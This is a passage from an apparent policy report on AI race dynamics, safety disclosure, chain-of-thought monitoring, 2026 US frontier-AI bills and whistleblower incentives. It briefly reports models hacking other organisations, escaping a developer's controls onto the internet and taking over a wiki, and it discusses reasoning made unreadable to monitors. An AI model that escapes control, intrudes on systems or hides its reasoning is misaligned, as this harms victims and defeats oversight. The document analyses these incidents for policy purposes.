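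Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate these effects with the Cold War. The Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957, and the United States, now knowing that it was narrowly behind, hurried to launch its own satellite about four months later. In the missile race of the same years, the United States had bad information. Nikita Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", and the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. By the time the United States learned the truth in 1961, it had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. But the United States went on to produce more than 1,000 by 1965, so the mistake can't fully explain the build-up. Because Emery-Xu and colleagues chose these cases to illustrate their model, the cases can't test it.

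### How well the models fit today's developers

AI developers know roughly what their own models can do, and they can test rivals' models on the day of release, so they can't return to the ignorance that gives the best results in both theoretical models. Disclosure mainly changes what they know about models that rivals are still using internally.

A small lead has not settled the contest so far. Several developers sell competing models, and the lead has changed hands, which suggests that decisiveness is low. But a company that expects the first self-improving AI to put its developer far ahead of everyone else will behave as if decisiveness were high, even if that expectation is wrong.

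The basic versions of both models also assume that only the winner can cause a disaster. In 2026, models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all broke into other organisations' systems, so a developer can do harm without winning. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that a race becomes more dangerous as the loser's precautions matter more, however much the competitors know about each other, because being careful lowers a competitor's own chance of winning while everyone shares the benefit.

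Neither model lets a team prove that it is being careful. Their results are about disclosing capability and give no reason to keep safety practices secret.

Real developers also make a new choice with each model and can respond to what their rivals did last time. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change speed at any moment. Safety research advances at a fixed rate, and if the more advanced firm gets ahead of that research, a disaster that would end both firms' profits becomes possible. The firms could agree to go no faster than safety research, each threatening to race if the other breaks the agreement. The threat is less effective if firms can hide their progress until they deploy a model, because a firm that cheats can build a lasting lead before its rival notices.

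Their formulas show how quickly hidden progress must be discovered for the agreement to hold. Suppose that a firm developing at full speed multiplies its own profits by 2.7 each year and cuts its rival's by 55%. Safety research advances half as fast as full-speed development, and both firms discount future profits at 30% a year. If getting ahead of safety research brings an 11% chance of disaster each year, the limit is about three months. If the chance is 18%, the limit is about 14 months. When the risk is low enough, no amount of openness will stop the firms racing, and when it is high enough, they can hold back even with long delays. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could shorten the delay by admitting an outside evaluator such as METR to track their internal research.

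People may react less calmly to learning that they are behind than the models assume. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants could take unsafe actions that paid more immediately and moved them ahead faster, but raised their own chance of a setback if they won or tied. Falling behind made participants act less safely, whereas Emery-Xu and colleagues expect a competitor who is far behind to ease off. But the participants risked only their own winnings, and a manager who might cause a shared catastrophe could be more cautious.

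### Warnings and incidents

News of an accident can help a rival make its own systems safer without helping it build a better model. Anthropic searched its records because OpenAI had announced a break-in by one of its models, and it found break-ins by its own models. But such news can also advertise a model's abilities, since a model that breaks into a well-defended company is very good at hacking as well as dangerous.

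*When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) models a lab that can prove its tests have found a danger. A public warning lets defenders protect themselves. But dangers turn up more often in advanced projects, so the warning also suggests to a rival that the lab is ahead. An advanced lab has more to lose if the rival speeds up, so it keeps quiet more often.

In Ding's numerical example, 18% of advanced labs with evidence of a danger publish it, compared with 28% of less advanced ones. The rival speeds up after 61% of warnings. When labs can also warn defenders confidentially for almost the same reward, nearly a third of both kinds of lab report, the rival speeds up after only 8% of public warnings, and the reduction in accident risk is more than six times as large. These figures come from invented inputs, but the reasoning supports offering a confidential channel alongside a public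 one. It also shows that if the reward for public warnings is large enough, the extra racing causes more accidents than the warnings prevent.

Real-world evidence is suggestive at best. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its unreleased Claude Mythos Preview had found serious flaws in widely used software. OpenAI soon expanded its programme of cybersecurity access for trusted users, but the programme had been running since February, and Ding accepts that public records can't show whether the announcement changed OpenAI's release plans. In a clearer case, OpenAI reported that it launched a targeted effort on the Navier–Stokes problem in mathematics within days of hearing rumours of a breakthrough elsewhere. Rumours of progress were enough to redirect a leading lab, although these rumours had nothing to do with safety.

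### OpenAI and Anthropic compare their progress

In November 2026 OpenAI gave its rivals an unusually direct view of its progress when its chief scientist published the pretraining loss of its models in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, after the first and largest stage of training, so lower is better. Pachocki put GPT-3.5 at about 0.99 and GPT-4 at about 0.91, and said that a model at about 0.76 had begun to produce breakthroughs in mathematics.

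Competitors could learn a lot from OpenAI's figures. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted a line to them and found that OpenAI's loss had fallen by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year since, seven times as fast. A rival reading this learns that OpenAI has found a way to improve much faster, but not what it is. Pachocki admitted that the figures give "competitors a clearer picture of where we stand", but judged that the industry's need for shared safety measures outweighed this.

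The figures were meant to support a plan for slowing down. Pachocki proposed that developers adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements. Each would promise not to cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. In Fudenberg and Koh's terms, publishing the loss of unreleased models would shorten the time in which a company could cheat.

Anthropic replied to OpenAI's disclosure within two weeks. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's own loss curve and offered to work on shared measures. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, quoted in Mowshowitz (2026), *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, had already thanked OpenAI for sharing more than Anthropic did. OpenAI's disclosure may have made Anthropic's silence more awkward, a small case of the unravelling that economists predict, though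 Kaplan's stated reason was to respond "in kind" to a valuable contribution.

Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, had doubts about using loss as a limit because it misses much of what makes a model capable and companies could easily game it. Kaplan also expected a cap to push companies towards more reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that rewards models for completing tasks well. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimates how much progress would continue under a cap. Among models that anyone can download, those with the same loss still improved about half as fast as the best models overall (plausible range 35% to 75%), so a cap might at most halve the pace of progress. Ivanov isn't sure that the estimate applies to the leading companies, which would put more effort into other kinds of training if a cap stopped them lowering their loss.

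The two companies' curves are also hard to compare. OpenAI measured its models on its own private code, so a rival can't repeat the test unless OpenAI shares the data. A common limit would need a common test that no developer could train on, and probably an outsider to run it.

### Whether rivals keep their models' reasoning readable

Many AI models write out their reasoning before they act, and developers use software to check this "chain of thought" for signs of trouble. OpenAI has said such monitoring would probably have caught the Hugging Face attack if it had been running. But companies may be able to make models more capable or cheaper by letting them do more of their reasoning in forms nobody can read.

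Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, want developers to report regularly on how well others can monitor this reasoning. They propose five disclosures:

- access for qualified outsiders to the raw reasoning and to details of the model's design
- a score for how easily a human can follow the reasoning
- a score for how faithfully it reflects what the model actually computed
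- the share of harmful behaviour that the monitor misses
- how much better a monitor does with the reasoning than with the model's actions alone

A check of what OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind already publish found that none reported all five items, but each item was reported by at least one developer, so reporting the full list looks feasible.

Davies and Bearman argue that most developers value readable reasoning but hesitate to make sacrifices for it unless their competitors do too. Suppose that keeping it earns a developer 10 if its rival also keeps it and 4 if the rival doesn't, while abandoning it earns 8 if the rival keeps it and 6 if the rival doesn't. The developer will keep it if it thinks its rival is more likely than not to do the same. Proof of what the rival has done would therefore lead the developer to make the same choice. But if abandoning it while the rival kept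 it earned 12 instead of 8, both developers would abandon it, whatever they disclosed to each other.

GPT-6 Astra is a discouraging example. OpenAI reported "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability" compared with its earlier models, but released the model anyway in September 2026. A US senator was among those who questioned the company about the decrease. Davies and Bearman conclude that reputational pressure alone may not be enough. Rivals also learned that a company can give up some readability and still release its model, which is not the reassurance that disclosure was supposed to give. They would probably have guessed this from the model's behaviour, but later and with less certainty.

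### Publishing the research itself

AI 2040, a plan by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, would go much further by making research methods public too. In the plan, the United States and China agree to slow AI development and check each other's compliance. Under "total research transparency", the public could see almost all of the code, experiments and training runs of every frontier project. Model weights, much of the training data and some technical settings would stay inside guarded data centres. With outgoing data limited to about one megabyte a second, a thief would need almost four months to copy a ten-terabyte model. Anyone could also pay to run experiments inside the data centres.

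Under the proposal, rivals could read about a new algorithm at once, so inventing it would bring a company little advantage. For example, a company would have little reason to develop models that reason in a form people can't read, because its models would be harder to monitor and its rivals would get the benefit too. Outside experts could also check safety claims, so officials would depend less on advice from the companies they regulate.

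The AI Futures Project lists the drawbacks of its own proposal. It very roughly estimates that about 67% of algorithmic progress would leak, compared with 47% if auditors filtered what left the data centres and 14% if researchers stayed sealed inside them. Secret projects could use whatever leaked. Companies might avoid safety research that could embarrass them, since they could no longer hide the results. The leading developers and much of the US executive branch would probably oppose the proposal. The group accepts these drawbacks because it worries more about badly designed regulation than about secret projects.

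The case for sharing methods is much weaker without an agreement to slow down. Sharing helps laggards catch up, and in Armstrong and colleagues' model a close race is the most dangerous kind. A treaty that limits everyone's speed would make a close race less dangerous, but a company that published its methods on its own would give away its lead. The danger also depends on how hostile the rivals are. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe find that when rivals are very hostile, the shared risk falls if the laggard catches up, but when hostility is low, a wide gap is safer.

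A leader could also share its methods in exchange for a rival's restraint. *The IAEA Solution*, by Stafford and Trager, models a pact in which the laggard agrees not to pursue one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty works partly this way, since countries that give up nuclear weapons get help with civilian nuclear power. An AI pact would need discoveries that are valuable to the laggard but don't help it build the technology it gave up. Finding them may be difficult when the same algorithm can improve both a medical model and a hacking model.

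### What foreign competitors learn

When an American developer publishes information, Chinese developers can read it too, and they may publish nothing comparable in return. Davies and Bearman limit their argument about coordination to US developers, so it doesn't show that an American company would feel reassured while a Chinese competitor disclosed nothing. Officials may also react to news of a foreign lead by urging their own companies to hurry.

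The danger depends on the kind of information disclosed. A Chinese lab can learn from a loss figure how far behind it is, but a training method could save it months of work. A model's raw reasoning is closer to a method than it looks, because other developers can train their own models on it, so Davies and Bearman would show it only to qualified outsiders. A description of how a company handles incidents reveals much less.

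Secrecy may also protect less than companies hope. The AI Futures Project thinks it would be extremely difficult to keep algorithms from a determined state, partly because researchers can carry the important ideas in their heads. If foreign spies can get the algorithms anyway, withholding them mainly keeps them from domestic critics and smaller companies. Americans can also learn about Chinese AI, since anyone can download and test the models that developers such as DeepSeek and Qwen release. Those developers' unreleased models are as hard to examine as American ones.

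An evaluator inside each company could confirm that the company had stayed below an agreed limit while keeping the details private, which would reassure rivals without helping them much. This arrangement would cover Chinese developers only if China let such evaluators in. AI 2040 assumes that China would, with American and Chinese inspectors monitoring the data centres where companies develop new models.

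## How does disclosure change what governments do?

Inspectors in a data centre are useful only if a government acts on what they find. SB 53's supporters also expect officials to act on what they read in developers' filings, but governments have incentives of their own. Officials who learn of a danger can do something about it, and voters can blame them if they don't. Legislators who have passed a disclosure law may feel they have dealt with the problem. A government that hears about a very powerful model may want to restrict it or to have one of its own.

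### Facts that led to rules

Discrimination in lending had been illegal in the United States since 1968, but officials had little idea where to look for it without data from lenders. The Home Mortgage Disclosure Act of 1975 made lenders publish where they made their loans. In 1988 Bill Dedman's newspaper series *The Color of Money* used these figures to show how rarely Atlanta's banks lent in black neighbourhoods. The next year Congress made lenders report each applicant's race and income as well. In 1992 the Justice Department won a $1 million settlement from Decatur Federal, an Atlanta lender, in its first major lending discrimination case.

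The toxics inventory had a similar effect on Congress. The first national figures, published in 1989, showed that factories had released 2.7 billion pounds of toxic chemicals into the air in 1987. By then, the Environmental Protection Agency had set limits for only seven hazardous air pollutants in almost two decades. In 1990 Congress listed 189 and ordered the agency to regulate the industries that emitted them. The figures helped supporters of the law, but President George H. W. Bush had promised new clean-air legislation before the figures came out.

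In both cases, somebody outside government had to use the data. The mortgage figures had been available for more than a decade before Dedman's series, and the officials who collected them could have done the same analysis.

### Why publicity matters as well as information

Officials sometimes know about a problem and do nothing until the public knows too. In *News Droughts, News Floods, and U.S. Disaster Relief* (2007), Thomas Eisensee and David Strömberg studied the American response to about 5,000 natural disasters around the world between 1968 and 2002. The government was less likely to send relief if a disaster coincided with the Olympic Games or another big news story. Since the Olympics do not change how much harm a disaster does, the difference must have come from the lack of news coverage.

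Sending relief is much quicker than passing a law, and attention can fade before a legislature passes one. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reported that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their AI bill in September 2026, two months after the Hugging Face breach. *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* (McDaniel, 2026) found lawmakers more willing to regulate but warned that legislation might be slow. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) counted eleven AI bills that had passed a House committee by 17 September, none of which had reached the House floor.

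### Officials who would rather not know

A report can also put the person who receives it at risk. Suppose an official thinks there is a 10% chance that a certain model will cause a disaster. The disaster would do 20 units of damage to the official's career if nobody had warned them, and 100 if a warning was in their files. Acting on a warning would prevent the disaster but do 5 units of damage, because the company would complain and colleagues might call the warning a false alarm.

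Without a report, the official's expected loss is 2. With one, it is 10 if the official ignores the report and 5 if the official acts on it, so the official acts. But the official would have been better off without the report, and so has a reason to favour high reporting thresholds and ask few questions.

This result depends on whether other people can find out about the warning. If the warning stays secret even after a disaster, the official loses only 2 by ignoring it, so doing nothing becomes the best choice. Confidentiality can therefore encourage companies to report and officials to ignore what they receive. SB 53's incident reports and internal-use summaries are exempt from California's public-records law.

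The *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill from the Texas Republican Nathaniel Moran, contains a partial remedy. It would keep developers' reports from the public, but the Secretary of Commerce would have to tell ten congressional leaders about them, including the leaders of both parties in each chamber. The secretary would have 48 hours to do so after a report of an imminent or continuing serious risk, and 30 days after any other report. A secretary who failed to act on a warning would know that political opponents had heard about it.

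Officials sometimes face consequences for ignoring warnings. The Securities and Exchange Commission received six substantive complaints about Bernard Madoff's business between 1992 and 2008 but never uncovered his fraud. Its inspector general described the complaints in a public report in 2009, and the commission's failure became a scandal in its own right.

Freedom-of-information laws, which let anyone request government records, make it harder for officials to quietly ignore a warning, but also give them a reason not to write things down. In 2015 British Columbia's information commissioner found that a ministerial aide had deleted emails covered by a request about missing women. A court later fined the aide $2,500 for lying under oath about it, and the province passed a law on documenting government decisions.

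Such cases may be unusual. Robert Hazell, Ben Worthy and Mark Glover interviewed British officials for *The Impact of the Freedom of Information Act on Central Government in the UK* (2010) and found little evidence that the act had generally made records worse. Some officials thought it was riskier to have no record of a decision than to have to release the record. The interviews are weak evidence, since people who avoid keeping records may not admit it.

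There is firmer evidence that these laws improve officials' conduct. In *Sunshine as Disinfectant* (2014), Adriana Cordis and Patrick Warren compared American states before and after the states strengthened their laws. Corruption convictions of state and local officials roughly doubled at first and then declined. Cordis and Warren attribute the rise to better detection and the decline to a fall of about 20% in corruption itself.

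The US Federal Reserve's interest-rate committee taped its meetings, but most members thought that staff erased the tapes after writing the minutes. In 1993 they learned that transcripts existed going back to 1976, and the Fed agreed to publish them with a five-year delay. This gave researchers an unusually clean comparison of what members said before and after they learned that the public would read their discussions.

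In *Transparency and Deliberation Within the FOMC* (2018), Stephen Hansen, Michael McMahon and Andrea Prat used software that sorts text by topic to compare the committee's meetings before and after the Federal Reserve agreed in 1993 to publish its transcripts. They expected newer members to change the most because they still had reputations to build. After 1993, those members brought more data to the discussion of the economy, which suggests they prepared better. In the policy debate that followed, they took less part in the back-and-forth and kept closer to the chairman's topics. Hansen and colleagues also measured how much later speakers picked up each member's words, and concluded that the gain from preparation outweighed the loss from conformity.

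Officials deciding whether an AI model is too dangerous to release might respond in both ways. The five-year delay in publishing the Fed's transcripts probably matters, because a transcript published the next day would put members under more pressure to agree. But the Fed's committee meets on a fixed schedule and has to decide something each time, whereas an AI regulator might avoid a transcript by not meeting.

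### A disclosure law in place of a stricter one

Legislators can use a disclosure law to show that they have acted. In 1964 the Federal Trade Commission adopted a rule requiring strong health warnings on cigarette packets and in advertisements. Congress replaced it in 1965 with a law that required a milder warning, on packets only, and for several years barred the commission and the states from requiring warnings in advertisements. Manufacturers later argued in court that smokers had known the risk because of the label. In *Cipollone v. Liggett Group* (1992), the Supreme Court held that a later version of the federal law blocked some claims by smokers about inadequate warnings.

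AI laws show part of the same pattern. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which compares state bills with foreign rules and voluntary practice up to June 2026, found that the stricter state bills failed while modest ones close to what developers already did became law. This doesn't prove that disclosure displaced stronger rules. California's Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 a year before he signed SB 53, so the realistic alternative in 2025 may have been no law. Fourteen months after signing SB 53, he proposed safety standards and an emergency shutdown power, so passing a disclosure law did not stop him from seeking stricter rules.

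### When a warning attracts the wrong attention

A company that reports a dangerous capability also tells the government that the capability exists. In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter warning President Roosevelt that Germany might develop an atomic bomb, and the letter helped start the American project to build one.

Governments may also restrict what is disclosed to them. Inventors have to describe an invention to get a patent, and under a 1951 law the US government can order them to keep it secret if publication might harm national security. More than 5,000 such orders are in force. Daniel Gross studied an earlier version of the policy in *The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation* (2023), using more than 11,000 patent applications that the government made secret during the Second World War. The orders kept the inventions out of view, but companies that received them moved their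 patenting into other fields, and fewer inventors built on the work.

AI developers have reason to expect similar treatment. Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, said in July 2026 that the Commerce Department had used export-control powers to restrict access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 because they were so good at hacking (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident*, 2026). If frank reports about capabilities often lead to restrictions on sales, companies will be less frank.

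Moran's bill would increase this risk for developers. It would require them to report a model that can greatly speed up AI research if that could have serious implications for national security, and the Commerce Department could pass the report to intelligence agencies. Officials might ask whether the model is safe, but they might equally ask how soon the military can have it or whether China is close behind.

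### What Washington and California did in 2026

| Date in 2026 | Measure | What it would do | Position in early December |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 June | Great American AI Act, a discussion draft | Set federal rules for frontier developers and block state rules for three years | Still a draft |
| 23 June | AI Incident Reporting Act | Require confidential reports to the Commerce Department within 7 days | Not enacted |
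| 23 July | FRONTIER Act | Require safety frameworks, audits and incident reports; allow emergency orders; block similar state laws | Not enacted |
| 23 July | AI Kill Switch Act | Require developers to be able to shut down a model, and let the government order it | Not enacted |
| 21 August | OpenAI's request to amend SB 53 | Extend the act to models in training or testing | Apparently not adopted |
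| 29 September | White House Accord on Super Intelligence | Commit six companies to internal controls and audits | Voluntary, with no legal force |
| 18 November | Governor Newsom's proposal | Add safety standards, outside oversight and a shutdown power | Not enacted |

The Congress that received the three bills ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill that has not passed by then must be reintroduced. On 26 November Lieu, who will chair the House Democratic caucus, still wanted to pass the Kill Switch Act before that date, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Associated Press' *Senator proposes select committee on AI* (2026) describes Senate Democrats debating how to set guardrails quickly once the next Congress meets. Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports that the party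 was still presenting its AI plans in early December.

Federal work on AI legislation began before Hugging Face announced its breach, so not everything after July was a response to it. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), by the California Republican Jay Obernolte and the Massachusetts Democrat Lori Trahan, dates from six weeks before the announcement. It followed the Illinois bill and a White House order on AI security, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Moran's reporting bill was ready three weeks before the breach became public. LawAI, a legal research group, links the change of mood in Washington to Anthropic's announcement of Mythos in April, which was also a disclosure, but of a model's capabilities rather than an accident.

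The FRONTIER Act is harder to classify. Obernolte and Trahan introduced it two days after OpenAI admitted responsibility, but Baeza Garcia (2026), in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, reports that it came from their June draft, and a bill with licensing rules and an appeals process takes more than two days to write. The shorter deadline for reporting incidents did look like a response. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* notes that it fell from 15 days in the June draft to 72 hours in the July bill, and considers this sensible after that week's events. But New York and Illinois had already chosen 72 hours, so the sponsors may have copied them.

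The Kill Switch Act, which Lieu and Moran introduced on the same day, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a developer to limit, suspend or shut down a model. Ignoring an emergency order could cost $20 million a day. Developers would also have to report some incidents and preserve evidence, including the model's weights. Lieu cited the breach as proof that the bill was necessary. The breach certainly helped promote the bill, but two days was probably too little time to design it.

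The clearest effects of the breach came later. *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reports that in August the breach led Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, to ask for new language in the FRONTIER Act on containing models. The breach also prompted OpenAI's request to California. Both requests were reactions to information that a victim and a developer had published voluntarily. No government is known to have acted on a report that SB 53 required, so these events show the effect of publicity but provide little evidence about that law.

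### OpenAI's amendment and the White House accord

Constantin reports that OpenAI asked California to make developers watch for serious incidents while models are still in training or testing. OpenAI defined these narrowly, as behaviour that could get a model past another organisation's security and expose that organisation's confidential information. The Hugging Face attack, which had embarrassed OpenAI most, would clearly qualify, but the earlier signs that could have let OpenAI prevent it might not. The first warning came in late May, when staff saw models reach the open internet. It probably would not qualify, because the models had got past OpenAI's own controls, not another organisation's. The takeover of the German wiki might not qualify either, unless the agents had reached confidential data.

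Legislators also had little chance to adopt the request in 2026, because OpenAI published it ten days before the end of California's legislative session.

Five weeks later, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House accord (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The companies agreed to monitor their models for dangerous abilities and unintended hacking, to have an internal team and then an external auditor check those controls, and to have an independent board committee oversee everything. The hacking clause closely matches incidents that three of the signatories had disclosed since July, so those incidents probably shaped the text.

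All four layers send information upwards inside the company. The external auditor reports to the board, and the accord, as Mascellino describes it, gives neither the public nor the government a right to see the results. A board that learns of a problem may well fix it, since its members could be liable for ignoring it. But outsiders will not know whether the audit happened, and the accord, which Trump called "morally binding", has no penalty for skipping it.

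*Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the text only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility". The text mentions possible future laws, so both men can claim support from it. It could become a first draft of regulation, or Congress could cite it as a reason not to regulate.

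An arrangement that depends on one president's approval can also end quickly. In October 2023 President Biden ordered developers to send the government their safety-test results for models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, in January 2025.

### Would a federal law weaken the states' rules?

Pre-emption, in which federal law overrides state laws, has been the main obstacle to a federal statute. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. The moratorium would have replaced those laws with almost no federal rules, whereas the 2026 proposals combine pre-emption with federal duties.

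The sponsors' *Section-by-Section Summary* of the FRONTIER Act, from the office of Rep. Lori Trahan, names the laws of California, New York and Illinois as the targets of the Act's pre-emption clause. States could no longer impose their own substantive duties on developers concerning audits, incident reports or transparency about catastrophic risk. They would keep their general laws, their protections for children and their rules on how people use AI.

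For now, the federal duties would be stricter than California's:

| | SB 53 | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Content of the safety framework | The company chooses its approach | Commerce Department sets minimum requirements |
| Loss of control of a model | Reportable if it causes death or injury | Reportable whether or not anyone is hurt |
| Normal deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours |
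| Outside check | Company describes its own use of third parties | Annual audit; licensed verifier for the largest developers |
| Maximum main penalty | $1m per violation | $1m per violation per day |
| Power to stop a model | None | Emergency orders, for up to 90 days at a time |

The second row matters most after the events of 2026. Under the definition in the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), OpenAI would probably have had to report the Hugging Face breach, because its models had escaped its control. Because the penalty is daily, a violation lasting 30 days could cost $30 million instead of $1 million, and state attorneys general could sue for it if they opted in.

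The danger is that the federal rules would be hard to extend later. A state that found a gap in them could not fill it, and Newsom's November proposal might be impossible to enact in its current form. The Commerce Department could exempt companies by raising the act's thresholds for computing power, revenue and spending, but it could not lower the thresholds to cover more companies. If researchers learned to train dangerous models with less computing power, only Congress could bring those models under the act.

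Developers might also go months without either state or federal duties. They would have a year after enactment to publish their federal frameworks, and the sponsors' summary gives no separate start date for pre-emption. If pre-emption applied immediately, the state duties would end before the federal ones began. Congress could prevent this by adding one sentence that keeps each state duty in force until its federal replacement takes effect.

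Londono, writing for the libertarian Cato Institute, argues that a patchwork of state rules is costly and confusing. The argument is good in general but applies less to these three laws, because a developer can write nearly the same documents for all of them. The cost would rise if more states passed laws or the existing ones diverged.

Reactions to the June draft show how hard the bargain is to strike. The draft would have barred states from regulating the development of AI models for three years, and industry, civil society and labour groups all opposed it (Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*). A safety group complained that it did too little about "dangers of advanced AI" (Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026)). LawAI said Congress should not pass it, but thought a similar bill with narrower pre-emption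 and stronger federal powers would be an excellent first step. The July bill moved some way in that direction by pre-empting fewer kinds of state law, though its summary mentions no three-year limit.

The White House can weaken state rules without legislation. In December 2025, Trump ordered the Justice Department to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. A frontier AI bill by Utah Republican Doug Fiefia died in the state senate in 2026 after the administration sent a letter opposing it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Fiefia then defeated a sitting state senator, so opposing the White House over AI did not end his career, even in a Republican state.

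### Why developers lobby on both sides

A disclosure law may satisfy the demand for regulation or increase it, and a developer's position on the law depends partly on which it expects. Suppose a company thinks there is a 40% chance of a strict law that would cost it $500 million, for an expected cost of $200 million. A disclosure law would cost it $20 million. If passing the disclosure law cut the chance of the strict law to 10%, the total expected cost would fall to $70 million, and the company should lobby for disclosure. If the disclosures revealed so many problems that the chance rose to 50%, the total would be $270 million, and the company should oppose it.

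Developers that already publish safety frameworks have another reason to support a disclosure law, since it makes their rivals bear the same expense. Writing a framework costs them fairly little. They may worry more about what officials do with the information, including imposing restrictions that have little to do with safety.

Large developers also care about which government makes the rules. In August 2025 OpenAI asked Governor Newsom to treat companies as complying with California's rules if they had signed the EU's Code or made a testing agreement with the federal government. Companies find it cheaper to follow one rule than several, and easier to lobby one legislature than fifty. The industry had wanted uniform national standards for years when the FRONTIER Act's sponsors promised them in place of a patchwork (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national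 rules for advanced AI*, 2026).

Companies and their leaders have funded political groups that support these positions. Leading the Future, a political fund that opposes most state AI regulation, started in 2025 with more than $100 million from backers including the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Anthropic gave $20 million in 2026 to a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. The rules Anthropic supports fit its stated concern about safety, but they also resemble what it already does, so it is unclear from the donation whether safety or self-interest matters more.

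OpenAI's change of position on SB 53 fits the calculation above. Before the breach, the company could hope for a weak state law or none at all. Afterwards, a stricter law looked likely, and a company that proposes an amendment can at least write the first definition.

### Whether anyone can use the reports

An agency needs enough skilled people to understand what companies send it. American banks sent the Treasury's financial-crime office 4.6 million reports of suspicious activity in the 2023 financial year, about 12,600 a day. Előd Takáts explains in *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (2011) how too many reports can leave an agency knowing less. If the fine for missing a crime is very high, banks report transactions they hardly suspect, and investigators can't tell which reports matter. He suggests lowering the fines or charging banks a fee for each report.

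Frontier AI has too few developers to produce that many reports. Five large developers reporting every three months would send California's Office of Emergency Services 20 summaries of internal-use risk a year. The office mainly deals with fires and earthquakes, and someone there would have to judge whether each summary was convincing. Moran's bill might bring in more reports, because it covers dangerous capabilities as well as incidents, and almost any new leading model might be good enough at hacking to require a report.

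The federal government has had little capacity to oversee AI. In 2024 Congress allowed up to $10 million for the institute that later became CAISI, the federal AI testing centre. Britain's equivalent had started the year before with £100 million. The Institute for Security and Technology warns that compulsory tests before release would be effective only if CAISI had the staff and tools to keep up with every new model. The FRONTIER Act relies on private verifiers for much of this work. This saves public money, but officials must still license and supervise the verifiers and decide within days whether an alarm justifies an emergency order.

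The European Union gives its officials much more power over developers than California does, but lets the public read less of what developers write. Besides receiving developers' full frameworks and model reports, the Commission can demand documents, test a model itself, and order a company to restrict or withdraw it. Its AI Office had more than 125 staff in 2025, and frontier models are only part of their work. Because most of what the office receives is confidential, Europeans have little way to tell whether it reads the reports carefully or acts on them.

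## When does it pay an AI lab employee to speak out?

An employee who is thinking of reporting a concern to the EU's AI Office or California's Attorney General has to guess whether anyone there will act on it, and how the company will respond if it finds out. Few people can estimate either with much confidence, but the decision depends on comparing what speaking out might achieve with what the employee might lose by it.

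### Putting numbers on the choice

Speaking out is worthwhile for the employee if

c × V > p × L × (1 − q × r)

Here c is the chance that speaking changes anything, and V is what the employee would give up to bring about that change. The right-hand side is the expected loss, where p is the chance of punishment, L is the money at stake, q is the chance of proving retaliation afterwards, and r is the share of the loss that a court would then restore.

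Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in April 2024, provides a realistic figure for L. In a New York Times report that NZ Herald republished, he put his vested equity, the stake in the company he had already earned, at roughly $1.7 million. The other numbers in this table are invented.

| Assumptions | Expected loss | What the change must be worth to the employee |
|---|---|---|
| 50% chance of punishment, 20% chance of proving it and recovering everything, 5% chance of changing anything | $680,000 | $13.6 million |
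| Same, but a 60% chance of proving it | $340,000 | $6.8 million |
| Same as the top row, but a 10% chance of punishment | $136,000 | $2.7 million |
| Same as the top row, but a 25% chance of changing anything | $680,000 | $2.7 million |

On these numbers, a law that triples the chance of winning in court helps less than a safe way to report anonymously or an official who takes the report seriously. Few people would give up $13.6 million to change one decision at work, so anyone who speaks out at these odds must care a great deal about strangers or about their own conscience.

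The sum also understates how bad the gamble is. Kokotajlo said the equity was about 85% of his family's net worth, which implies a net worth of about $2 million. Economists often assume that losing a given percentage of one's wealth hurts a rich person and a poor person equally. On that assumption, an uncompensated 50% chance of losing the $1.7 million is as bad as losing $1.2 million for certain, although the expected loss is only $850,000.

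Other employees risk losing more than shares. *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act Suggestions & Policy Analysis* (Gitau, Sayidali et al., 2026) points out that many staff at frontier developers hold visas that depend on their employer, so dismissal could force them to leave the country. When several colleagues know about the same danger, each may also wait for someone else to take the risk of speaking out.

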